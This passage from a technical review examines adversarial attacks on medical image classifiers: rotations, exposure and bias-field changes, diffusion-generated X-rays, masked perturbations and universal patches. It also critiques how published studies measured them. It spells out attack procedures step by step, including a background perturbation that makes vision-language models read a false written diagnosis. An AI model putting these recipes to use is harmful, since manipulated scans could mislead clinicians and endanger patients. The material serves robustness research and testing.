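*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) likewise puts misclassification first and uses the loss to break ties. The order matters with three or more classes because a correct prediction can then have a higher loss than a wrong one. For example, if the classifier gives the correct grade a probability of 0.35 and two others 0.33 and 0.32, it predicts correctly with a loss of 1.05. If it gives the correct grade 0.40 and another grade 0.60, it predicts wrongly with a loss of only 0.92.

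For the 10,644 fundus photographs in Ma and colleagues' test set, the search needs about 1.3 million model evaluations, which take 22 minutes at 1,000 images a second. Adding five shifts along each axis multiplies the work by 25, to about nine hours. That is practical for a test but too slow to repeat on every pass through a training set.

Rotation steps of one degree are probably small enough. A pixel at distance $r$ from the centre moves by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, so one degree moves the edge of a 224-pixel image by about two pixels. An angle between two whole degrees is at most half a degree from one of them, which shifts the image by about one pixel at the edge and less towards the centre. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) supports this for everyday images, where a finer grid of 7,500 rotations and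 shifts lowered accuracy only slightly.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the rotation angles at which a network misclassifies an image often lie in separate ranges. A network may fail at 12 and 20 degrees but be right at 16, so bisection is an unreliable way to save time when testing.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a fundus classifier grades 90 of 100 photographs correctly. It grades 60 of these correctly in all 122 versions and misgrades each of the other 30 in ten versions. It misgrades the remaining ten photographs in every version.

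Average-case accuracy, the share of all 12,200 versions that the classifier gets right, is 87.5%. Worst-case accuracy, the share of photographs that it gets right in every version, is 60%. An attacker could change 30 of the 90 correct predictions, a success rate of 33%, even though average-case accuracy shows a loss of only 2.5 points.

The average is the better guide if photographs arrive at random angles. (For one image, the share of versions that stay right is close to what Zhang and colleagues call probabilistic robustness.)

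A tester can also report accuracy at the worst single angle for the whole set, which is like testing with a wrongly mounted camera. In *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jérémie, Daucé and Perrinet (2026) rotated ImageNet photographs through the full circle. Their ResNet-101 classified 81.7% of upright photographs correctly and 66.8% at the worst shared angle, around 160 degrees. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when they chose the worst angle for each photograph separately, as an attacker would. They picked each angle by its loss alone, so accuracy in the true worst case may be slightly lower.

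Adding transformations to the test grid can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so two published results are comparable only if their grids use the same ranges and spacing.

### Whether the diagnosis survives

Rotating a whole image keeps every lesion in place relative to its surroundings, so the diagnosis stays the same as long as nothing important leaves the frame. Mirroring preserves some diagnoses but not others.

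On a normal frontal chest X-ray, most of the heart is on the viewer's right, because the viewer sees the patient as if face to face. Mirroring moves most of the heart to the left and makes the letter that marks the patient's side appear backwards. A radiologist would suspect a processing mistake or dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart lies on the right side of the chest.

Most findings on a chest X-ray still hold after the image is mirrored. A pneumothorax is still a pneumothorax, and an enlarged heart is just as wide. None of the 14 disease labels in ChestX-ray14 names a side, so a network that detects a finding in the original image but misses it in the mirrored one has made an error. The cause may be the reversed letter on the side marker rather than the anatomy, and a tester can check this by covering the marker in both versions.

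Mirroring changes the correct answer when the side is part of the diagnosis. A mirrored X-ray of a normal chest looks like dextrocardia, in which the heart points to the right. A left pneumothorax would be reported as a right one, and a doctor who trusted the report might drain the healthy side. Gas under the left diaphragm is often in the stomach, but gas under the right can mean a perforated bowel, and mirroring can make either look like the other.

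A fundus photograph mirrored left to right looks like a photograph of the other eye. Mirroring doesn't change the correct grade of diabetic retinopathy, which depends on the lesions, not which eye has them. It does matter if the software also records the eye, guides laser treatment or compares the photograph with earlier ones. A mirrored photograph would probably fail an identity check based on the blood vessels, but a rotated one could pass if the software aligns images first.

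Mirroring a retinal photograph top to bottom is riskier when testing a glaucoma classifier. Specialists compare the thickness of the nerve tissue above and below the centre of the optic disc, and in a healthy eye the tissue is usually thickest below. A healthy disc can therefore look suspicious when turned upside down, so the test should not use this kind of mirroring.

People may notice that an image has been rotated or mirrored even when the correct diagnosis stays the same. A chest X-ray tilted by 30 degrees looks wrong to anyone, so a tester should separately report failures from rotations of up to about five degrees.

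### Empty corners, cropping and blur

A square image rotated by 30 degrees within its original frame loses about 15% of its area at the corners, and the software must fill an equal area of empty space. On a tightly framed X-ray, the missing parts may include the outer lower edge of a lung, where a small effusion shows first. If the only sign of the disease is cut off, "no effusion" is a reasonable label for what remains. Fundus photographs lose less when the whole circular image of the retina fits inside the frame, because their corners are already black, but many cut off the top and bottom of the circle.

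The way the gaps left by rotating an image are filled can also cause errors. Engstrom and colleagues normally filled them with black, but also tried reflecting the image at its border. Networks trained with one filling lost a good deal of accuracy when tested with the other.

Rotating an image can blur it through interpolation. Most rotated pixels land between the positions of the new grid, so the software averages neighbouring values. Suppose a microaneurysm is a single pixel 40 grey levels darker than the retina around it. If the dark pixel lands where four pixels meet, each of them ends up only 10 levels darker. Mirroring, quarter-turns and shifts by whole pixels don't mix values, so interpolation can't cause a classifier's failures under those changes.

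One control covers all of this. The tester turns the image by the angle that misled the classifier and then turns it back, using the same filling. The result is upright, with the same parts missing and at least as much blur. If the classifier gets this control right and the rotated image wrong, the orientation is to blame. If it gets both wrong, the missing corners or the blur are enough to explain the failure, and the tester should count it separately. (Because the control has been through interpolation twice, it may blame blur a little too often.)

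In everyday photographs, the corners aren't the main cause. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs placed on a larger black background, so that no rotation or shift cut anything off. The grid search still reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4%. Jérémie and colleagues retrained their network on photographs cropped to a circle, which has no corners to lose, and turning each photograph to its worst angle still reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 39.3%. Neither result rules out blur as a cause.

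### Training on rotated and mirrored images

A network that has seen rotated images in training should cope better with them. Finlayson and colleagues trained their chest X-ray network with 45-degree rotation and horizontal mirroring. For fundus photographs they used full rotation and mirroring in both directions, along with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. All 122 versions in the search above therefore fall within the range of both networks' training. Finlayson and colleagues didn't attack either network by rotating or mirroring whole images, so their results don't show how much protection this gave. (Their patch attacks rotated only the patch.)

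Engstrom and colleagues did measure the protection, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst case | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| One random rotation and shift | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random choices | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

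On ImageNet, random augmentation raised accuracy on randomly turned and shifted photographs from 63.4% to 68.6%, but it barely changed worst-case accuracy and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten percentage points. This would be expected if only a few versions of each image are misleading, because a single random choice rarely hits one of them. Training on the worst of ten versions finds them more often but takes about six times the computation. So if a developer reports only that a network "was trained with rotation", readers can infer little about how it will perform against an attacker.

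Training a network against small pixel changes does not make it robust to rotation. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on L∞ attacks, and its accuracy under the grid search was only 6.0%. Combining rotation with a pixel attack lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the drops each caused alone.

Mirroring chest X-rays during training teaches the network to ignore which side the heart is on. This is harmless for the 14 usual findings but unsuitable for a system that should detect dextrocardia or identify which lung has collapsed.

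### What medical tests have measured

None of the fundus or chest X-ray experiments in the earlier sections rotated or mirrored the whole image as an attack. For skin photographs, *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* describes tests of melanoma classifiers under changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and horizontal mirroring. In one test set, 16 of 101 lesions got inconsistent predictions, but this count includes failures from brightness and contrast changes, so the share due to rotation or mirroring could be much smaller. Across three test sets, the median change in one model's predicted probability was only 0.014, which suggests that many of the changed predictions were already near the decision threshold.

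The same tests included averaging the predictions for several altered copies of each image, which didn't improve the AUROC. Engstrom and colleagues raised their standard ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2% by taking a majority vote over its predictions for randomly rotated and shifted copies. Both results can be right, because AUROC doesn't measure worst-case accuracy.

Doyen and Dadario (2022) make a broader claim in *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare*, that fooling a model is possible "just by rotating the imaging scan". Their only reference for this is the 2019 *Science* article by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, which illustrates rotation with a photograph of a mole. For evidence that rotation works, that article cites Engstrom and colleagues, who tested digits and everyday photographs. The claim may be true of scans, but none of these three groups tested it on one.

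The *Science* article discusses rotation because choosing a camera angle to get a claim approved might be an "ethical gray zone" and not plain fraud. A dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, but a radiographer has much less freedom because chest X-rays have a standard position and a large tilt would need explaining.

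## Changing texture, lighting and appearance

An attacker can also change how the whole image looks, by altering its lighting or texture or by having a generative model redraw it. The search has the same form as the one for rotations:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \ell(h(A(x;\phi)),\,y)$$

Here $A$ is the kind of change and $\phi$ stands for its settings. For blur, $\phi$ is a single number, its width. For a lighting change, it is a map of how much to brighten each part of the image, and for a generative model, it is the input that determines what the model generates.

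A pixel norm is again a poor way to limit the change, because brightening a mid-grey area by 10% moves every value by about 13 grey levels, yet few people would notice. Attackers instead restrict the transformation's parameters $\phi$, usually by requiring brightness to vary smoothly. They can then follow the gradient of the loss with respect to $\phi$. Gradient search worked badly for rotation but works better here, probably because it can adjust hundreds or thousands of parameters rather than three.

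### Exposure attacks on fundus photographs

Exposure multiplies the light in a photograph. Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading*, therefore give each pixel value its own factor, so that 1.2 means 20% brighter. If the attacker can choose every factor freely within a limit, the result looks like noise. (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski make the same complaint about an attack that multiplies fundus pixels by random speckle, which people can see at first glance.) To get something closer to uneven lighting, Cheng and colleagues borrow a method that photographers use to merge several exposures of one scene:

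1. Make several copies of the photograph, each multiplied by $2^{e}$, with $e$ between −λ and λ.
2. Split each copy into a Laplacian pyramid. Its top level is a small, blurred version of the image, and each level below holds finer detail.
3. Blend the copies at each level, using weights that add up to 1 at every point.
4. Rebuild the photograph, compute the loss, and move every weight a small step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
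5. Repeat from the third step.

If the copies have factors of 0.5, 1 and 2, and their weights at some point are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the blend multiplies that level of the pyramid by 1.2 there. At a coarse level, the change spreads over a wide area and looks like uneven lighting, while at the finest level it can affect a single lesion. For example, a factor of 0.5 at the finest level would halve the contrast of a microaneurysm.

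A second version replaces each weight with a small filter, so each point mixes its neighbours as well as the exposures. This gives the attacker many more settings to adjust and allows local blurring and sharpening. Cheng and colleagues tested both versions on EyePACS photographs covering all five grades, using three fine-tuned networks.

| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | EfficientNet |
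|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.0% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| Iterated FGSM, smoothed gradient | 100% | 62.9% | 18.9% |
| Exposure, weights only | 98.6% | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Exposure, with filters | 99.6% | 84.6% | 81.8% |

*Success rates from Cheng and colleagues. The pixel attacks had a limit of 32 grey levels.*

With full access, the weights-only attack worked almost every time, and the structural similarity between its images and the originals never fell below 0.97. The best pixel attack reached 0.95. But these pixel attacks had limits of 16 to 64 grey levels, whereas Ma and colleagues' PGD attack misled their fundus network on every image by changing pixels by no more than one grey level. A pattern of +1 and −1 grey-level changes has a structural similarity of at least 0.98 even on a perfectly smooth background, according to the formula in the section on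 minimum perturbations. A pixel attack with a suitably small limit would probably have stayed closer to the original than the exposure attack did.

The filter version is more interesting because it transfers to other networks. It had the highest transfer rate in four of the six pairings of networks, and iterated FGSM did better in the other two. The rate depends heavily on the settings, though, so the attack may not reach 80% on other networks. Enlarging the filters from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 cut transfer from ResNet-50 to MobileNet from 84.6% to 36.5%, and using five pyramid levels instead of three cut it to 25.2%.

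The attack also changes the photographs a great deal. Structural similarity was about 0.7 at best, and Cheng and colleagues note that the attack tends to overexpose the image. They point to its good score on BRISQUE, a measure of how natural an image looks. But BRISQUE doesn't compare the image with the original, so it can't detect whether overexposure has erased a lesion. For example, if an exudate has a value of 220 in one colour channel and the retina around it has 180, multiplying both by 1.5 takes them above the maximum of 255. Clipping then sets both to 255, and the exudate disappears from that channel.

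*PSScreen V2* (2025), a paper on screening for several retinal diseases, associates broad variations in a fundus image with brightness and colour, and fine ones with the edges of small lesions and vessels. If so, an exposure attack confined to the coarse levels should not change the grade a clinician would give the image. The attack published by Cheng and colleagues can also change the finest levels, and they don't report that any clinician regraded the altered images.

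### A smooth brightness field on chest X-rays

Uneven radiation can leave an X-ray brighter in one area than in another. Researchers call this pattern a bias field. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, multiply the X-ray by such a field and choose its shape to mislead the classifier. They work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into an addition:

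$$\log x'_i = \log x_i + \sum_{t,l} a_{t,l}\,u_i^{\,t}\,v_i^{\,l}$$

The sum is a polynomial in the position $(u_i, v_i)$ of pixel $i$. If the only term is $0.2u$, with $u$ running from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, the brightness rises smoothly across the image until the right edge is 22% brighter. Tian and colleagues use terms up to degree 10, so the attack has at most 66 coefficients to adjust. The attack can also bend the coordinates $u$ and $v$ with a grid of 16 by 16 control points, which warps the field without moving the anatomy.

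The attack increases the loss while penalizing large coefficients and large movements of the control points. It takes ten steps of size 0.06 for every setting. The penalties encourage a gentle field but don't limit how bright or dark a pixel can become.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three networks to separate pneumonia from normal in a collection of 5,863 X-rays, with clean accuracies of 88% to 89%.

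| Attack | Success with full access | Success after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 0–0.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner L2 | 100% | 0–1.1% |
| FGSM | 29–68% | 0–0.7% |
| Bias field | 34–39% | 6–20% |

*Ranges across three networks, from Tian and colleagues. They set the maximum perturbation to 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels.*

When the attacker has full access, requiring smoothness reduces the attack's successes by about two-thirds. Tian and colleagues argue that smoothness improves transfer because a smooth field exploits weaknesses that networks share. Cheng and colleagues' results are evidence against this explanation. Removing the pyramid from their weights-only attack made the change noisier, yet transfer from ResNet-50 to MobileNet rose from 9.5% to 45.2%.

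The pixel attacks may have made changes too small to transfer. Tian and colleagues ran them with the default settings of Foolbox, an attack library whose methods then generally searched for the smallest successful change. Images changed just enough to cross one network's decision boundary seldom fool another network. The counts are also small. The lowest rate above zero is 0.18%, or one X-ray in about 550, so the 14.05% transfer rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet would be only 77 X-rays.

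The attack's success depends mostly on the broadest variations in brightness. Removing the lowest-degree terms from the polynomial cut success on ResNet-50 from 38% to 19%, while using a 4 by 4 grid of control points instead of 16 by 16 made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues also searched 240 attacked X-rays for the parts of the field that caused the error. They found them mainly at the top and bottom, and conclude that networks are sensitive to brightness there. But high powers of $u$ and $v$ are largest towards the edges of the image, so this pattern may partly reflect where the field was strongest.

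The rule about broad and fine variations in fundus photographs doesn't apply to chest X-rays, because pneumonia can appear as a broad pale haze over part of a lung. A smooth change in brightness can imitate or hide that haze. Tian and colleagues show altered normal images being classified as pneumonia and altered pneumonia images being classified as normal, but they don't report a radiologist's reading of the altered images.

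### Whether these classifiers depend on texture

A texture attack changes the fine surface pattern in an image but keeps the outlines. Interest in such attacks comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, 2018). In one example, a standard ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a cat as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%, after the cat's surface was replaced by elephant skin. Developers usually build medical classifiers on networks of this kind, so the classifiers might inherit a preference for texture.

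Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, think the experiment was unfair. In its images the borrowed texture also fills the background, and it brings colour and pieces of outline with it. They removed one kind of information at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on everyday photographs after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they cut each photograph into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% on the shuffled photographs. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. (Their smoothing removed only about half of the texture by their own measure, so the 80% probably understates how much texture matters.)

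*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that distorting colours, adding noise and blurring images during training reduce a network's preference for texture, while random cropping increases it. Two chest X-ray classifiers with the same architecture could therefore respond differently to the same texture change if they were trained differently.

Burgert and colleagues find that models rely most on colour for medical images, though this can't apply to greyscale X-rays. It is plausible for fundus photographs, where haemorrhages are red and exudates yellow, so small shifts in tint are worth testing on fundus classifiers.

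Texture is harder to test because it can be a sign of disease. Scarring can appear on an X-ray as a fine network of lines across the lung, and smoothing a fundus photograph can erase microaneurysms. A classifier that changes its answer when the texture is altered may therefore be right to do so. A fairer attack would alter only patterns that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as detector noise.

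### X-rays generated from an altered report

Generative models allow much larger changes. *CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) generates new chest X-rays from altered radiologists' reports. It uses chest X-rays with reports from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large public collection, and reduces each report to a list of 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule" or "enlarged heart", that a radiologist helped define. The method changes the list at random, adds or removes sentences in the report to match, and gives the new report to a version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The model never receives the patient's own X-ray, so the result shows a different, imaginary chest.

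Some changes stay within one disease. For example, a report of effusion that mentions fluid might instead mention the meniscus sign, the curved upper edge of the fluid. Other changes add a concept from a second disease. CoRPA does not use the classifier or optimize the changes to raise its loss, so it is closer to a stress test than to the attacks described so far.

Across seven classifiers, the success rate averaged 47.3% for changes within a disease, 88.2% when the report gained a second disease, and 80.1% overall. For the 88.2% figure, a classifier counted as correct only if its two highest-ranked labels were the old disease and the new one. This rule is strict, since six labels form 15 possible pairs and a classifier that ranked the labels at random would fail 93% of the time.

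The rule makes even less sense for healthy patients, because the classifier had to rank both "healthy" and the added disease in its top two to count as correct. If it ranked pneumonia first and effusion second for an image with pneumonia added, it would count as fooled. Healthy reports made up 1,620 of the 3,590 in the test set, and each produced four images with a disease added. These images were 56% of all the second-disease images.

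The 47.3% is fairer evidence, since the correct label stays the same by design. But it includes errors the classifiers would have made anyway and others caused by the generator. Average AUROC fell from 0.65–0.85 on the real X-rays to 0.52–0.55 on the generated ones, little better than guessing. This could be because the classifiers are fragile or because the generator doesn't draw what the reports describe. Images generated from the unaltered reports would distinguish between the two explanations, but Rafferty and colleagues don't include any.

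### The text-guided diffusion attack

The attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* starts from the patient's own X-ray and searches for a version that the classifier gets wrong. It uses Stable Diffusion, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, $z_0$, and can remove noise from that list, guided by a text prompt. The prompt is "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", where *t* is a made-up word with no fixed meaning.

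1. Compress the X-ray to $z_0$ and add random noise.
2. Turn the prompt into numbers with a text encoder.
3. Have the model estimate the noise, guided by those numbers, and subtract it.
4. Expand the result into a new X-ray and give it to the classifier.
5. Adjust the text encoder so that the classifier moves towards the wrong answer, leaving the image model and the classifier fixed.

If $\epsilon$ is the noise added (unrelated to the perturbation limit) and $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of it, the paper's formulas combine to give

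$$\hat z_0 = z_0 + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$$

where α is the share of the original signal that remains after noising. A perfect estimate would return the original list. The attack works by steering the model's estimate away from the true noise. At α = 0.9 an error in the estimate counts for a third of its size, and at α = 0.5 for all of it. The amount of noise therefore does much of the work of a perturbation limit, and a test report should state it.

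| Task and classifier | No attack | Carlini and Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| Many diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Many diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| Many diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

*AUROC, from the diffusion study.*

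The diffusion attack lowered the AUROC the most in every case. It also scored best on image quality, with an average structural similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. It did best on two other measures as well, LPIPS, which compares two images by a network's internal responses to them, and FID, which compares whole sets of images.

The attack is still weak. If every atelectasis attack had succeeded, every diseased X-ray would have scored below the threshold and every healthy one above it, and the AUROC would have been zero, as it was after Finlayson and colleagues' PGD attack. The AUROC was instead 0.39 to 0.56, so many of the attacks must have failed. The study's pixel attacks were probably faulty, as noted earlier, so outperforming them is little evidence that this attack is strong.

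The generator itself may also have caused some of the drop in performance. Compressing an X-ray and expanding it again loses fine detail, which may make the image harder to classify whatever the prompt. The study doesn't report the AUROC for X-rays that went through the generator with an ordinary, untrained prompt.

### When the classifier may be right

The main objection to generated images is that they may show a different disease. A generator trained on chest X-rays can draw an effusion, which a perturbation of one grey level can't. If the aim is to make a classifier report effusion, the search may well do it by drawing one. The classifier would then be right, and the attack would count as a success only because the label was wrong. CoRPA adds a second disease on purpose and changes the expected answer to match. The diffusion attack keeps the original label, so its results are valid only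 if the original diagnosis still holds for the altered image.

A small change to an X-ray can alter its clinical interpretation but barely affect an average image-quality score. In the diffusion study, a clinician therefore read the altered X-rays. The interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images.

The first figure is good evidence that most of the atelectasis images were fair tests, at least for this reader. The second is much less reassuring, because the reading changed for about one multi-disease image in four, and the usual definition of an adversarial image excludes those images. If an attack changed the classifier's answer on 80 of 100 such X-rays, and the reading stayed the same for 73.8% of those 80, only 59 would count as successes.

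Even the 95.9% is less precise than it looks, because the study doesn't report how many images the clinician read. It could be as few as 49, with two changed readings, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%. The paper gives the 73.8% only in its abstract and discusses the clinician evaluation as if the 95.9% were the whole result. It does recommend using several radiologists and formally measuring their agreement.

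Some of the changed readings may not be caused by the attack. A radiologist who reads the same difficult X-ray twice may list different diseases each time. Ghamizi and colleagues cite a 32% error rate for abnormal chest X-rays and warn that one physician may regard an image as adversarial while another accepts the classifier's answer. Without a second reading of some unaltered X-rays, it is impossible to tell how much of the 26.2% is ordinary variation.

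A clinician may read an image the same way before and after an attack and still disagree with the dataset's label. Suppose an X-ray is labelled "infiltration", the clinician sees a normal chest both times, and the attack changes the classifier's output from "infiltration" to "no finding". This meets the study's criterion for a successful attack with a stable interpretation, even though the classifier now agrees with the clinician.

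### Checking that the diagnosis survived

Before involving a specialist, a tester can quickly check a lighting change by dividing the saved image by the lighting field that was applied. This should return the original to within rounding. If it doesn't, clipping has destroyed some of the image information. Passing this check isn't enough, since a haze that software can remove may still look like pneumonia to a person. For fundus photographs with marked lesions, the tester can also measure each lesion's contrast before and after the attack.

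The specialists' readings then need a design that separates the attack from everything else:

- At least two specialists read the images in random order, without knowing which ones are altered or what the classifier answered.
- The set includes originals, attacked images, and controls that went through the same software with neutral settings, such as a flat brightness field, the unaltered report or an untrained prompt.
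- Some originals appear twice, weeks apart, to measure how often a reader changes an answer without any attack.
- Readers record each disease separately and can mark an image as unreadable.
- The tester draws the attacked images at random and states how many there were.

An attack counts as a success only if the readers agree on the same diagnosis for the original and altered images, and the classifier gave that diagnosis before the attack but not after it. Suppose an attack changes the classifier's answer on 70 of 100 correctly classified X-rays. The readers keep the diagnosis for 50 of the 70, change it for 12 and call 8 unreadable, so the success rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%. If the neutral controls alone mislead the classifier on 15 of the same 100 X-rays, the tester should report that figure alongside the success rate, because those errors occur without an attack.

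## Masks, patches and perturbations shared by many images

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could alter any part of an image and computed a new change for each image. In practice, an attacker may be able to alter only some of the pixels, or may want a single pattern that works on every image a clinic sends out.

Papers on such attacks use the word "mask" for three different things, so a test report should use more specific terms:

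- A pixel mask is a map of ones and zeros that marks where the attacker may change the image. The changes themselves can still be tiny.
- An occlusion hides part of the image, usually under plain black or grey.
- A patch replaces part of the image with a visible pattern that the attacker has computed to mislead the classifier.

### Limiting an attack to one region

PGD needs only a small alteration to respect a pixel mask $M$:

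$$x' \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\Big(\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x' + \alpha\, M \odot \operatorname{sign}(g)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ is PGD's projection step, $g$ is the input gradient, and α is the step size. The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, so the update leaves pixels unchanged where $M$ is 0. The random start must also be multiplied by $M$, or pixels outside the mask will change before the first step. Saving as JPEG can also change pixels outside the mask, because a change at the mask's edge can spread through its block of 8 by 8 pixels. The tester should therefore compare the reloaded image with an original saved the same way.

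A smaller mask usually requires a larger change to each value. The attack on the linear classifier in the section on fixed-limit attacks took a change of 0.68 grey levels when it could alter every value. It would take 6.8 if it could alter only a tenth of the values, and 68 if it could alter only a hundredth. Real networks give some regions more weight than others, so a tester who wants to know whether a region matters should repeat the attack with a mask of the same size and shape elsewhere.

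Restricting the attack to the lesions tests whether the classifier can miss disease that is still visible. The perturbation limit has to be small, because a large one lets the attack erase the lesion. *Extracting and Leveraging Nodule Features with Lung Inpainting for Local Feature Augmentation* (2020) uses a similar method on chest X-rays, placing realistic generated patches in the lung to change a classifier's prediction about nodules. A patch can remove the nodule's features completely. Removing a nodule is a forgery by the definition in the first section.

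An attack restricted to the background leaves the lesions untouched, so it tests whether irrelevant pixels can outweigh them in the classifier's decision. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) tested this kind of attack on a small number of everyday photographs. A white-box attack on the background pixels cut an Inception v3 network's average confidence in the correct class from 0.71 to 0.0002.

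The closest medical experiment attacked vision-language models rather than classifiers. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used segmentation software to find the diagnostic region, then changed only the ten largest squares they could fit outside it. The perturbation made these squares look to four surrogate models like a white page with a false diagnosis written on it. A second term in the loss drew the model's attention away from the diagnostic region.

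Another language model scored how well each attack altered the diagnosis while keeping it plausible. With Qwen2.5-VL as the target, the score was 0.43 at a limit of 4 grey levels, 0.57 at 8 and 0.74 at 16. Removing the attention term lowered the score at 16 grey levels to 0.55. These scores do not measure the share of diagnoses that were wrong, and they combine results for X-rays and other kinds of scan. A classifier that cannot read text may be less sensitive to a perturbation modelled on written text.

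A change of 16 grey levels is large on a smooth background, although Ghosh and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible. If half the pixels in a uniform grey window rise by 16 and the rest fall by 16, the formula given earlier gives a structural similarity of only 0.19.

### The black border of a fundus photograph

The border is the best region for this kind of test because it contains no retina, so the classifier is certainly wrong if a change there alters the grade. When the retina's circle just fits inside a square photograph, the border takes up 21% of the image. Its pixels are at zero and can only get brighter, so the attacker can't use the half or so that would need to get darker. An attack on the linear classifier would then need a limit of about 6.3 grey levels per pixel.

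None of the studies discussed here restricted an attack to the border. The closest is *FGR-Net* (2024), which used an ordinary PGD attack on a network that predicts whether a fundus photograph is good enough to grade. The attack brightened the borders of the two photographs shown, which *FGR-Net* interprets as a sign that the network is biased towards backgrounds lighter than black. But if the software clips pixel values, a black border can't get any darker, so PGD would brighten it whether or not the network had this bias. A border-only attack would settle whether it does. If the attack succeeded, the developer could reset the border to black before classification without losing diagnostic information.

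Gabriel and Yusuf magnified their chest X-ray perturbations tenfold and saw structured noise concentrated in anatomically informative regions, which they say explains why the network fails. However, a one-step sign attack changes every pixel by the same amount unless its gradient is zero or clipping stops it. The dark areas around the body may show little noise only because clipping kept their already dark pixels from getting darker. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) similarly found the outline of the lesion or eye in some perturbations, and dark splotches in those for fundus photographs. Such maps suggest regions to test, but only a masked attack can show whether changing a region is enough to cause the error.

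### Hiding part of the image

An attacker can also search for the position where covering part of the image most disrupts the classifier. A 32-pixel-wide grey square moved in 16-pixel steps has only 169 possible positions in a 224-pixel image, so software can try them all. This counts as an attack only if the disease is still visible. If the square covers the only sign of disease, the classifier should change its answer, and an unchanged answer is more worrying.

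In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues used occlusion in this second way. They trained networks on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and on fundus photographs from Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 images labelled for glaucoma. Some networks were given whole images, some were given images with the lungs or optic disc removed, and others were given only the lungs or disc.

On the chest X-rays, networks tested with the same kind of occlusion they had trained on reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93 for effusion. Even with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, the AUROC for pneumonia was at least 0.74. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60. Networks trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs left. A radiology resident who looked at X-rays without lungs found 2 of the 35 conditions present, and one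 of those was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when the lungs are removed.

The networks must therefore have used cues that the resident didn't, such as pacemakers or marks near the edge of the image. Some of these cues may be legitimate, since fluid can show just outside the outline of the lungs. But if a network relies on the background, an attacker can exploit that by altering the background.

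For fundus images, the AUROC was 0.68 on whole photographs, 0.58 without the disc and 0.78 with only the disc. These results look more reassuring at first, but the visible area had the shape of each patient's disc, so its size could help the network classify the image. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged this area in the glaucoma photographs alone, the AUROC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0, although disc size alone isn't a sign of glaucoma. A tester who hides lesions should likewise use the same shapes on healthy images, so that the covering doesn't show which images are healthy.

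### A patch that works on any image

A patch has no perturbation limit. The attacker may give its pixels any value, but it has to work on images the attacker hasn't seen and wherever it lands. Finlayson and colleagues write the search as

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $A$ pastes patch $p$ onto image $x$ at position $l$ after a rotation and change of size $t$, and $\hat y$ is the answer the attacker wants. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the images, positions, rotations and sizes. In practice the software works from random samples:

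1. Draw several training images, each with a random position, angle and size.
2. Paste the current patch onto each one.
3. Compute how the average log probability of the wanted answer changes with each pixel of the patch, and move those pixels to raise it.
4. Repeat with new draws.

Averaging the logarithm of the probability favours a patch that works reasonably well on every image. Suppose one patch gives the target class a probability of 0.5 on each of two images, and another gives it 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other. The average probability is 0.5 for both patches. The average logarithm is −0.69 for the first patch and −2.31 for the second, so the search selects the first.

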